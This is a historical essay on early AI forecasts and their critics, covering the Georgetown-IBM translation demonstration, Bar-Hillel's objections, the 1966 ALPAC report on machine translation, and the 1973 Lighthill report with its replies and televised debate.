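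Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's case was largely correct as a criticism of methods, and for roughly the right reasons. The neural networks that eventually succeeded do not need anyone to write their rules down. But his case failed as a claim about computers as such, because those networks run on digital computers and routinely cope with ambiguous sentences. He was right that chess masters do not play by counting out moves, but Deep Blue won mainly by doing just that, at some 200 million positions a second. Many of AI's founders were also mistaken in believing that whoever got to the essence of chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

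Other sceptics fared worse. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI's boosters were wrong but "their critics were not always right". Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser replies that if the brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, a machine presumably can too. Taube also argued that translation needs an intuition that computers cannot have, and he was wrong. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a more careful case against automatic translation.

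Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has the best record in the period because he separated what was possible from when it would happen. In 1961 he said that if the brain is a machine, then a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He added the caveats that this result leaves out how long the imitation would take and that it requires a fully detailed description of the brain, which nobody could provide. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple, describable job. In 1963 he called research on brain-like networks important in the long run, but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. He was less successful in predicting the progress of Simon and Newell's approach, rule-of-thumb programming, from which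 he expected remarkable advances in ten or twenty years.

Shannon's example suggests that the evidence available at the time could support a sober view. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question then for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have shared the early excitement. With more than 40 hours, working as an analyst for a big funder, he thinks he would have reached a view close to Shannon's. He admits that he cannot know how the arguments would have looked to someone who didn't know what happened in the next fifty years. If he is right, though, a careful funder would have given little weight to the dates the founders predicted, and so would have learned little when those dates passed.

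### How typical the famous forecasts were

Studies of past AI forecasts are less useful here than their sample sizes suggest. Armstrong and Sotala took their 95 predictions from a collection that contractors gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts, a research group, published an edited version, and Muehlhauser sorted its 65 individual forecasts by who made them. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

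One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, such as machine-learning researchers, would have found different forecasts. The collection has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's. It cannot show whether AI researchers as a group have always thought success was a couple of decades away.

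Selective memory also biases the record, as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions illustrates. It classes forecasts as falsified or still open, with no category for those that came true. It lists only the chess prediction from Simon and Newell's four, and it omits Turing. It includes Minsky's disputed sentence from Life like any other entry. Anyone who learned the history from such a list would conclude that AI forecasters are always too optimistic, but according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models progressed faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts expected.

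Vague wording makes a fairer count difficult. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people forecasting ten or more years ahead have often written too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy, as Minsky did with "substantially solved". Forecasters can be more precise when someone requires it. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Of the founders' forecasts, only the one about chess was precise enough to have had such a clear answer.

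Most early AI researchers published no forecast. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early papers say nothing about how fast the field would move, and that doubters may have had less reason than optimists to write their views down. Researchers seem to have disagreed widely. Shannon described a chart on which a colleague had placed computer scientists by how close they thought computers were to thinking, from those who saw a glorified slide rule to those who believed computers were nearly thinking already. The first known poll, in 1972, found researchers far apart on when human-level machines would come. Even in Darrach's article, some of Minsky's colleagues call his timetable wishful and ask for 15 years, and a number of hardware engineers dismiss talk of independent-minded computers as "cybernetic hoopla".

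The founders did not persuade every outsider either. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had opened by saying that he was no expert on computers, answered that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that a computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "How long do we have to wait?" and "Will I live so long?" Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions still had six years left. Pierce later chaired ALPAC, the committee on machine translation.

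## The 1966 review of machine translation in the United States

When Pierce's committee first met, in April 1964, three US government agencies had been funding machine translation research for about ten years. Much of that funding followed the Georgetown-IBM demonstration of January 1954, and the committee later compared recent translations with those from the demonstration.

### How the 1954 demonstration worked

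Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic. He left convinced that a small working experiment would do more good than further theory. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructed how the experiment worked. The dictionary gave each of its 250 Russian stems and endings at most two English equivalents, with number codes that determined which one the program printed. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by checking the code of the ending that followed. The six rules used only neighbouring words, and the program did not distinguish nouns from verbs.

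Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin picked sentences that such a program could handle. Most were short statements about chemistry that followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes". None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. With more vocabulary, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. The dozen or so sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers liked best, depended on codes that Garvin had written specifically for them. The demonstration gave little idea of how well a computer would translate an ordinary Russian article, though Hutchins does not call it a fraud, since the program ran and produced the translations.

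The story made the front page of the New York Times. Reporters repeated Dostert's forecast of three to five years, and IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a special translating machine ready in the same period. Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim was to attract money, and he succeeded. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million. The Georgetown researchers abandoned the demonstration's coding after studying it for a few months, but the forecast based on it persisted.

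### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Dostert's five years ended in January 1959. A few months earlier, Bar-Hillel had visited almost every major American centre working on machine translation. By his own account, he had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject in 1952. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that about 150 people in the United States were now working on it, full or part time, at a cost of about $1.5 million in 1958.

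He thought that early success had misled researchers. They had solved many problems quickly and assumed that the few remaining ones would take only a little more effort, but those were by far the hardest. Many groups were still aiming at what he called fully automatic high-quality translation, which meant matching an average qualified translator without human help. He argued against this goal in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

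Bar-Hillel gave the example of a boy, Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. The grammar and nearby words don't settle which is meant, but English speakers see at once that it is a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Computers of the time had no such knowledge, so Bar-Hillel concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable one to choose correctly.

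His colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the knowledge. He replied that this would require a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they infer new ones as they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. A machine might conceivably make such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how to get it to make them when a person would.

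Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine could never have it. Today's language models routinely resolve the ambiguity in sentences like his, using knowledge acquired from enormous quantities of text rather than from an encyclopaedia written for them.

Bar-Hillel's reasoning supported a weaker conclusion than the one he sometimes drew. Because there was no serious proposal in 1960, he had good reason to expect no solution soon, and he opened the appendix by saying that the dream will not come true "in the foreseeable future". But in the main survey he called the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", and Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would never approach that of qualified translators. Dostert had also gone beyond his evidence when he gave a date on the basis of a small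 success.

He still did not want funders to give up on machines. He recommended that a computer produce a rough translation and a human "post-editor" correct it, and he thought commercial centres working this way had a serious chance of succeeding.

### What ALPAC was asked to judge

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were paying for the research. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. Besides Pierce, the members who signed its report were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had left the field disillusioned. The committee took evidence from several active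 researchers, but the head of the Georgetown project complained that it never consulted his team.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins with two possible grounds for supporting machine translation research. The research might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to cut costs soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. ALPAC judged machine translation on the second ground because the agencies had mostly paid for practical results, and this choice decided much of what followed. A project that needed thirty years to succeed was bound to fail this test, even if its science was sound.

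The committee then concluded that the government did not need more translation. About 500 translators were registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that sent work to specialists who worked at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Scientists could also learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

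ALPAC would have found idle translators and a government that spent only about $13 million a year on translation regardless of how well computers translated, and even if every forecast, including those made in 1954, had been modest.

### Quality and cost

To measure quality, Carroll took six English translations of a Soviet book about machines and thought, three by people and three by computers. He had 36 readers rate sentences from them on nine-point scales. Half the readers were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and half read scientific Russian well. They first rated how intelligible each sentence was. Then they saw the original, or for the undergraduates a careful English version of it, and rated how much this added to what they had understood. A high rating meant that the translation had lost a lot. Carroll also found that the average reader took twice as long to read unedited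 machine output as a human translation.

In a separate study by the American Institutes for Research, readers of unedited machine translations in physics worked 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When an editor had corrected the machine's output, readers were still 11 per cent slower and their comprehension was 13 per cent lower.

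ALPAC also estimated what it would cost an agency to have 11 million Russian words translated in a year:

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | A little over $80,000 |
| Machine output corrected by editors | Fair | $400,000 |
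| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

The committee offered these figures "with diffidence", and later accounts have made machine translation sound more expensive than the figures show. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2005) summarises the finding as "twice as expensive as human translation". ALPAC estimated that edited machine translation cost about 1.7 times as much as the cheapest human service and slightly less than translation by staff translators.

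Unedited machine output was far cheaper than any human translation, but ALPAC argued that the cost of readers' extra time cancelled the saving. A human translation from the Research Service cost $21.60 per thousand Russian words and unedited machine output cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. If the machine version took twice as long to read, each reader lost 0.08 of an hour, worth 80 cents at $10 an hour. The saving was therefore gone by the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely sent out 175 copies of most of its translations, and with 175 readers the machine version would cost about $126 more per thousand words than the human one.

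The calculation is less secure than it looks. ALPAC assumed that every copy had a reader, although it worried elsewhere about translations that nobody read. It also used Carroll's finding that reading took twice as long. With the 21 per cent slowdown from the other study, the break-even point rises from 18 readers to between 65 and 85. ALPAC's conclusion would still hold if all 175 recipients read their copies, but not if only a third did. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost of misunderstanding, which both the comprehension results and the printed samples suggest was common.

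Those samples were passages from a Russian article on space biology, translated by four systems since November 1964. The Air Force's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a system descended from Georgetown's work translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" can also mean "cage" and "fabric", so Bar-Hillel's problem occurred in real scientific prose.

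ALPAC printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system directly after these passages, including "TNT is produced from coal." It pointed out that the older translations were more readable, and called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because Dostert and Garvin had built the 1954 system around its sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever the article contained. Two of the four later systems were also still experimental. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that excellent results on simple or selected text had no practical significance. But anyone who skimmed those pages would have concluded that machine translation had become worse after a decade of public funding.

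At this point the early demonstration clearly did count against later work, because it was so polished. ALPAC did not mention Dostert's forecast of three to five years when it made the comparison, and the field would have had the same problem if a promoter had shown the same sentences without giving a date.

### From "not soon" to "hopeless"

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", a judgement about timing and usefulness. The committee added that nobody could rule out machine translation arriving suddenly, but it thought this very unlikely.

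The report also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. Yngve agreed that current machine translation served no useful purpose without editing. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, and said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the knowledge it required. The committee supported continuing the work "in the name of science", as long as nobody justified it by the prospect of better practical translation. It recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and expressly included experiments in translation.

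Some of those involved foresaw that people would take the verdict too far. In July 1966, before publication, the chairman of the Academy panel that had reviewed the report explained that he had asked Pierce for an extra statement because he feared the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well. Pierce proposed that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field.

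The shift from timing to possibility came soon after publication. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that the committee was "so skeptical of the possibility" of machine translation equal to human translation that it did not advocate spending on further research. This replaced ALPAC's standard, whether machine translation would be useful, with Bar-Hillel's standard of equality with human translators. It also turned a verdict about prospects into one about possibility. Nelson did quote the committee's remark that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but later in the article, so a reader who finished it could have pieced together the original verdict.

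It was easy to turn "no predictable prospect" into "impossible" because both verdicts led to the same budget. An agency that wanted Russian articles translated that year had no more reason to pay for machine translation under the first verdict than under the second. The committee also made the change easier by writing that the problem was not to meet "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation", which is easier to remember than a qualified statement about prospects.

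Hutchins writes that the message that reached the public and other scientists was that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards, he says, an interest in it was "something to keep quiet about" and almost shameful. At a conference in 1984, researchers held a panel on whether they might face another ALPAC. Thirty years after the report, many people still repeated as fact that machine translation had failed. Hutchins is a historian describing the mood in his own field, and he does not measure how many people thought this or why. But he describes people losing belief that machine translation was possible at all, not just that it would arrive by the predicted dates.

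The best evidence on the role of early promises comes from Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project in 1967. Nelson reports that he "readily" admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the possibility of ever achieving machine translation. The admission is more credible because Macdonald was speaking for the laboratory that had made the most famous of those claims, but it also suited him to blame old publicity rather than poor results. In the same interview he predicted "freely usable machine translation" within four to five years, and perhaps sooner.

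### How much ALPAC changed

The ALPAC report is usually said to have ended a $20 million research programme. Hutchins also writes that it ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, but he qualifies this in several ways.

ALPAC reported that $20 million had been spent over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. Hutchins found that this total included money for three conferences, a British research unit, and ALPAC itself ($59,000), as well as almost $1.4 million for linguistics in Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not regard as directly related to machine translation. The armed forces accounted for another $11.9 million without naming recipients, and Hutchins believes that much of this paid for computer equipment. He estimates that actual spending on American machine translation research was closer to $12 million to $13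 million.

Several projects had also ended before the report appeared. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project stopped in 1964. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson wrote in 1967 that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. ALPAC seems to have confirmed and publicised a decline that was already under way, and then made it hard to reverse.

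If the decline began around 1962, it came about three years after Dostert's deadline. The order of events fits the idea that a missed date cost the field its credibility. It fits just as well with the idea that sponsors were reacting to what they saw. By then they had Bar-Hillel's argument. They could also see that in 1962, after eight years' work, Georgetown still had to have people edit its output, and that the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Yngve, who remained committed to the research, wrote in 1964 that it had come up against a "semantic barrier": a machine would have to understand what it was translating. (American research budgets were also changing for reasons that had nothing to do with translation.)

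Early promises probably did more to inflate the funding than to end it. Hutchins thinks government bodies accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically and funded projects too generously. If the claims had been more cautious, the field might have been smaller in 1964, with less for a committee to cut and less public reputation to lose.

Sceptics may have contributed to the damage by setting the standard too high. After ALPAC, the US Air Force paid for a new inquiry, published as Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971), *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In it, the Air Force's evaluator, Zbigniew Pankowicz, argued that an "all-or-nothing attitude" had probably harmed progress as much as early announcements of quick and easy solutions. Lehmann and Stachowitz also report that Bar-Hillel by then thought he had used "high quality" in too absolute a sense, and accepted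 that quality depends on what the user needs.

A small number of people already found machine translation useful when ALPAC wrote about its absence. At Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited machine translations in the two years before Nelson's article. An official there told Nelson that they were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". Scientists at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, could have a machine translation overnight or a human one in two weeks, and they always chose the machine translation. ALPAC knew of two attempts to give readers unedited output and judged both unsatisfactory.

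Lehmann and Stachowitz recommended more research, arguing that "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". They ran the Texas project, so they stood to gain from that advice. The project closed four years later and restarted only in 1978, with money from the German company Siemens.

### The revival

Machine translation came back through users who did not insist on high quality. The Air Force installed the Systran translation system in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976. That same year, Canada began using Météo, which translated only weather reports. Hutchins explains that demand now came from multilingual administrations and international trade, which needed more than human translators could supply. ALPAC had considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies for translations from Russian.

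Hutchins believes that one of the four systems whose output ALPAC printed was a forerunner of Systran. The committee saw "no predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but somebody was paying to use it about four years later. By that measure of usefulness, Macdonald's forecast was not far wrong. Machine translation that a reader could mistake for a person's took much longer.

That kind of quality came from a different method, the statistical approach that IBM took up in the late 1980s. A 2008 post on the blog Earning My Turns, *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights of particle physics*, argues that ALPAC got the future "exactly wrong". The committee expected progress to come from detailed theories of language, but it came from statistics and communication theory, which Pierce, a communications engineer, should have known well. According to the post,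 DARPA resumed funding translation research because speech recognition, which used the same ideas, had made steady, measurable gains.

ALPAC's recommendations deserve the criticism, but its verdict has been judged too harshly. The committee was right that the rule-based systems it examined were poor and that nobody could say when good ones would come. It had no way to test a method that needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1965.

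Today's systems have reached the standard that Bar-Hillel thought unattainable, the quality of an average qualified translator, at least on the texts that researchers use to compare them. Human reference translations are no longer always better than the machine's. The 2025 WMT ranking put general-purpose language models among the ten best systems for English into Russian, but it was preliminary, relied on automatic scoring, and covered the opposite direction from the one ALPAC studied. Even so, the remaining disagreements are about which translation is better, whereas Carroll's scale had to start at "hopelessly unintelligible".

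## The 1973 Lighthill report in Britain

Six years after ALPAC reported, the mathematician James Lighthill used its verdict on machine translation in a case against AI as a whole. He made the case in a survey for the Science Research Council, then the main funder of scientific research in British universities. He called machine translation the field's most notorious disappointment and wrote that nothing since 1966 had undermined the American committee's conclusion.

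Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, had approached Lighthill in September 1971 and asked for "a considered appreciation" of AI, including "its promise and its needs", according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*. Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids, told readers he was writing as a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Agar, who studied Lighthill's papers, found that he charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. The council published the survey early in 1973, without Lighthill's comments on British research. The same volume, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), contains four replies.

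### The bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, "advanced automation", was work meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, proving theorems or assembling products. In Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, researchers used computer models to test theories about the brain and mind. He thought both had respectable achievements, though fewer than researchers had hoped. He also thought the two were less closely tied to each other than automation was to engineering and the brain studies were to biology and psychology.

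Category B was the "bridge" between categories A and C, and the B also stood for "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that mimics human abilities but does no useful job. Examples included machines that handled blocks with a camera and a mechanical hand, and programs that played chess or solved puzzles. Researchers justified this work by saying that it would yield general lessons for engineers and biologists. Lighthill took that argument seriously but found few such lessons. Machines used large amounts of computer time just to tell apart objects of very different shapes. Puzzle-solving programs worked only when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the puzzle. He concluded that the bridge was failing and that, without it, AI was not really one field.

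Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme, directly or indirectly, from Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh. Michie had reported to the same council on the state of computing in 1964. His diagram of the subject, which Agar describes as a dumbbell, had advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based studies of the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar calls Lighthill's use of it a remarkable irony, since Michie's laboratory had the most to lose.

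### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause for AI's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion in the number of possibilities a program has to check as a problem gets larger. Suppose that a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, and that its program checks every possible plan at a rate of a million plans a second:

| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
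|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three more steps ahead in the same time. Giving the robot more knowledge can make the problem worse, because it then has more to consider. With twenty actions to choose from instead of ten, checking every ten-step plan would take about four months. Lighthill therefore doubted that programs that worked with a few blocks on a table would ever work in a larger world.

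Researchers avoided the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities to ignore. If a heuristic leaves only two actions worth trying at each step, a program has 32,768 fifteen-step plans to check, which takes about 0.03 seconds. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but pointed out that people had to supply them. The best chess programs of 1972 played about as well as an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had told them how to judge a position, writing that "the intelligence contribution is human."

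### Three objections

Only one of Lighthill's objections to AI was about timing. He wrote that people had entered the field around 1950, and even around 1960, with hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972". The predictions that reached the public had gone beyond what most researchers expected.

Lighthill considered whether it would be fairer to judge the field only by its achievements. He decided that comparing them with past predictions was justified because scientists were still making wild ones. "Able and respected scientists" had written to tell him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill sensibly treated the earlier missed dates as a reason to doubt the new ones, which is the conclusion they best supported.

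Lighthill's objection that the methods did not scale up would have applied even if nobody had predicted a date. It counted against searching through possibilities and against general-purpose programs that relied on such searches. Like the failure of Dostert's hundred rule-tags, it left open whether some other method would work.

Lighthill's remaining objection, that AI was not a coherent field, was about how to organise research. Even if a good translation program had arrived on schedule, he could still have classed it as automation and wanted engineers to be responsible for it.

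Lighthill came close to denying that machines could ever be intelligent, but he did not go that far. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", which is a claim about distance, and that imitating the brain's ability to organise itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments", which leaves the possibility open. He also refused to speculate about anything after 2000, because he thought it too uncertain to guide decisions about research. He was firmer about timing before 2000, and he was correct. He reported a general conclusion among those who had studied problem-solving programs that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century.

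Lighthill found missed expectations in every category of research but still supported automation and brain studies, so missed expectations alone cannot explain his recommendations. He suggested that discouragement was worse among robot builders because they had voiced the greatest expectations. But he thought their work differed from the rest because it served neither industry nor biology.

### Winograd's program and Lighthill's own forecasts

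Some researchers told Lighthill that they had shared his pessimism until they read a recent thesis by Terry Winograd of MIT. Winograd had written a program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack them, queried commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done.

Lighthill added a postscript about Winograd's thesis, which he called "exceptionally good". He admitted that it had succeeded beyond anything the builders of hand-eye machines had dreamt of. But he attributed much of the success to the detailed knowledge of the table-top that Winograd had put into the program. Even with a large computer and very sophisticated programming, the conversation was slow, and a wider range of subjects would run into the combinatorial explosion. He thought the thesis had contributed most to the study of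 how people use language, so he counted its main benefit under category C.

Today's language models converse about almost any subject, and nobody had to program each subject as Winograd programmed his blocks. Lighthill's doubts about extending Winograd's method were reasonable, but they were a poor guide to what computers would eventually do with language.

He also forecast that AI would split up over the 25 years from 1972, with automation moving closer to particular industries and brain studies joining psychology and neurobiology. He expected robot building to keep disappointing people, lose prestige and eventually lose funding.

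Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, checked how the survey had held up. Lam, a former civil servant, judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong:

- Lighthill had seen good progress in recognising print, and by 1990 there were marketable products that did it.
- He had called the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", which was still mostly true, although machines could verify signatures and Japanese systems could read clearly written characters.
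- He had called spending on the recognition of ordinary speech wasted, and no system for continuous speech had yet reached the market.
- He had seen little prospect of translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable, but several were on sale, Systran among them.

Lam added that Lighthill had not foreseen the use of artificial neural networks as a technology. Lighthill had seen some value in studying them as models of the brain. Software that emulated neural networks was for sale by 1990, and the networks later became the basis of systems that recognise handwriting and speech, translate and hold conversations. AI became more specialised for a time, as Lighthill predicted, but the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models.

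Lighthill's forecast that basic AI research would lose funding could have helped cause that loss, because he made it in a report to the body that funded the research. Lam acknowledges the objection that there might have been more progress if Lighthill's advice had not held back some of the work.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the longest reply on the central question. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. He argued that its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical or used by any animal. Lighthill had given no reason why this was not worth studying for its own sake.

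Sutherland called the failure of the wilder forecasts "irrelevant to assessing the actual merit of what has been achieved". He wrote that it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what evolution took a million years to produce. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. In his view, nobody could yet say "how far (or how soon)" heuristics would overcome it, and Lighthill's pessimism seemed "almost an act of faith". Sutherland conceded that no one knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. Neural networks now do something similar by learning from examples which possibilities are worth considering.

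He thought much less of the British work, writing that little of it was first-class and that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, and wanted Britain to send young researchers to America, attract some Americans and buy a compatible computer.

John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, reviewed the council's volume in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He agreed with Sutherland that the three categories left no room for AI's own scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems. He used chess to show why experiments with no practical purpose were worth doing. Lighthill had assumed, as the first chess programmers had, that a program's skill lay in how it judged positions. Experiments showed that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more.

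McCarthy also answered Lighthill's example of automatic aircraft landing, where conventional engineering had outdone human pilots without AI. He wrote that this worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was sure to be clear, but that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy conceded more about predictions than Sutherland did. He wrote that every now and then someone devised a general scheme for intelligent behaviour and believed any knowledge could be fitted into it. In at least two cases this belief had led to published predictions of what computers would do and by when. The dates therefore rested on confidence in a particular method, and they failed because the inventors were wrong about it. McCarthy wished such people would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He had himself bet £250 on chess programs improving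 by 1978, but said he would not be extremely surprised to lose. He saw no way to set a date after which the lack of a master-level chess program would make AI as a whole a disappointment.

Michie, who had recently polled researchers about when human-level machines would arrive, said little about dates in his reply. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their views, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot work. He argued that robots were test equipment for theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels were for theories of flight, and that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, was the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds. The comparison suited Lighthill, an expert on fluids. Michie admitted that the equivalent science in AI was still "at a primitive stage". He also asked for an American computer.

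The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and argued that many of the programming ideas credited to AI had come from elsewhere. He called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. He thought it would be disastrous to cut off everything that carried the label, and equally disastrous to give it all privileged access to money.

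Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, believed the main justification for AI was that it could help explain human thought. Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side and credits him with coining the term "cognitive science" in his reply. But Longuet-Higgins wrote that he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic research, because the same general problems kept turning up in vision, language, chess and mathematics. So even some of Lighthill's allies did not want to abandon everything in category B.

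None of the five defended the missed predictions. Those who disagreed with Lighthill argued that the predictions were the wrong test.

### The debate on television

In the summer of 1973, the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The billing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, cited earlier predictions that robots would compete with people, and even outstrip them, by 2000. It described Lighthill as "very pessimistic about the possibility" of using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence.

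In his written survey, Lighthill had called the goal remote and declined to look beyond the end of the century. Calling it a mirage implied that nobody would ever reach it. As with the press report on ALPAC, the public received a judgement about prospects as one about possibility, although here Lighthill himself was apparently willing to argue for the stronger claim.

In *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) wrote that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and asked why anyone would say the field had failed after 25 years. Lighthill had wondered in his survey whether men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. McCarthy wrote in response that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI.

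In the debate McCarthy tried an argument from Lighthill's own subject. Scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled being "completely floored" when Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast, which McCarthy regretted, because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. (In a letter McCarthy wrote in 1974 he had nevertheless called the editing fair.)

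If McCarthy remembered the exchange correctly, it suggests that a long wait for results was enough to make Lighthill lose patience with a subject, even when he was not accusing its researchers of making extravagant promises.

### Why the council turned against basic AI

Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his report was less independent than it looked. Bushell writes that by the early 1970s the council worried that British AI research was not delivering the promised results. Missed promises therefore had some influence before Lighthill started work. But the council was also receiving a growing number of applications for AI grants, and both main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. It would have had to choose what to fund even if researchers had promised very little.

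Lighthill believed that research should stay close to practical problems long before he encountered AI. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he held back an important 1952 paper for sixteen months to rewrite it so that aircraft engine designers would understand it. He believed that a successful school of applied mathematics needs close contact with the places where people use its results. Someone with these views was likely to approve of automation and to distrust programs that moved imaginary blocks, regardless of any predictions about them.

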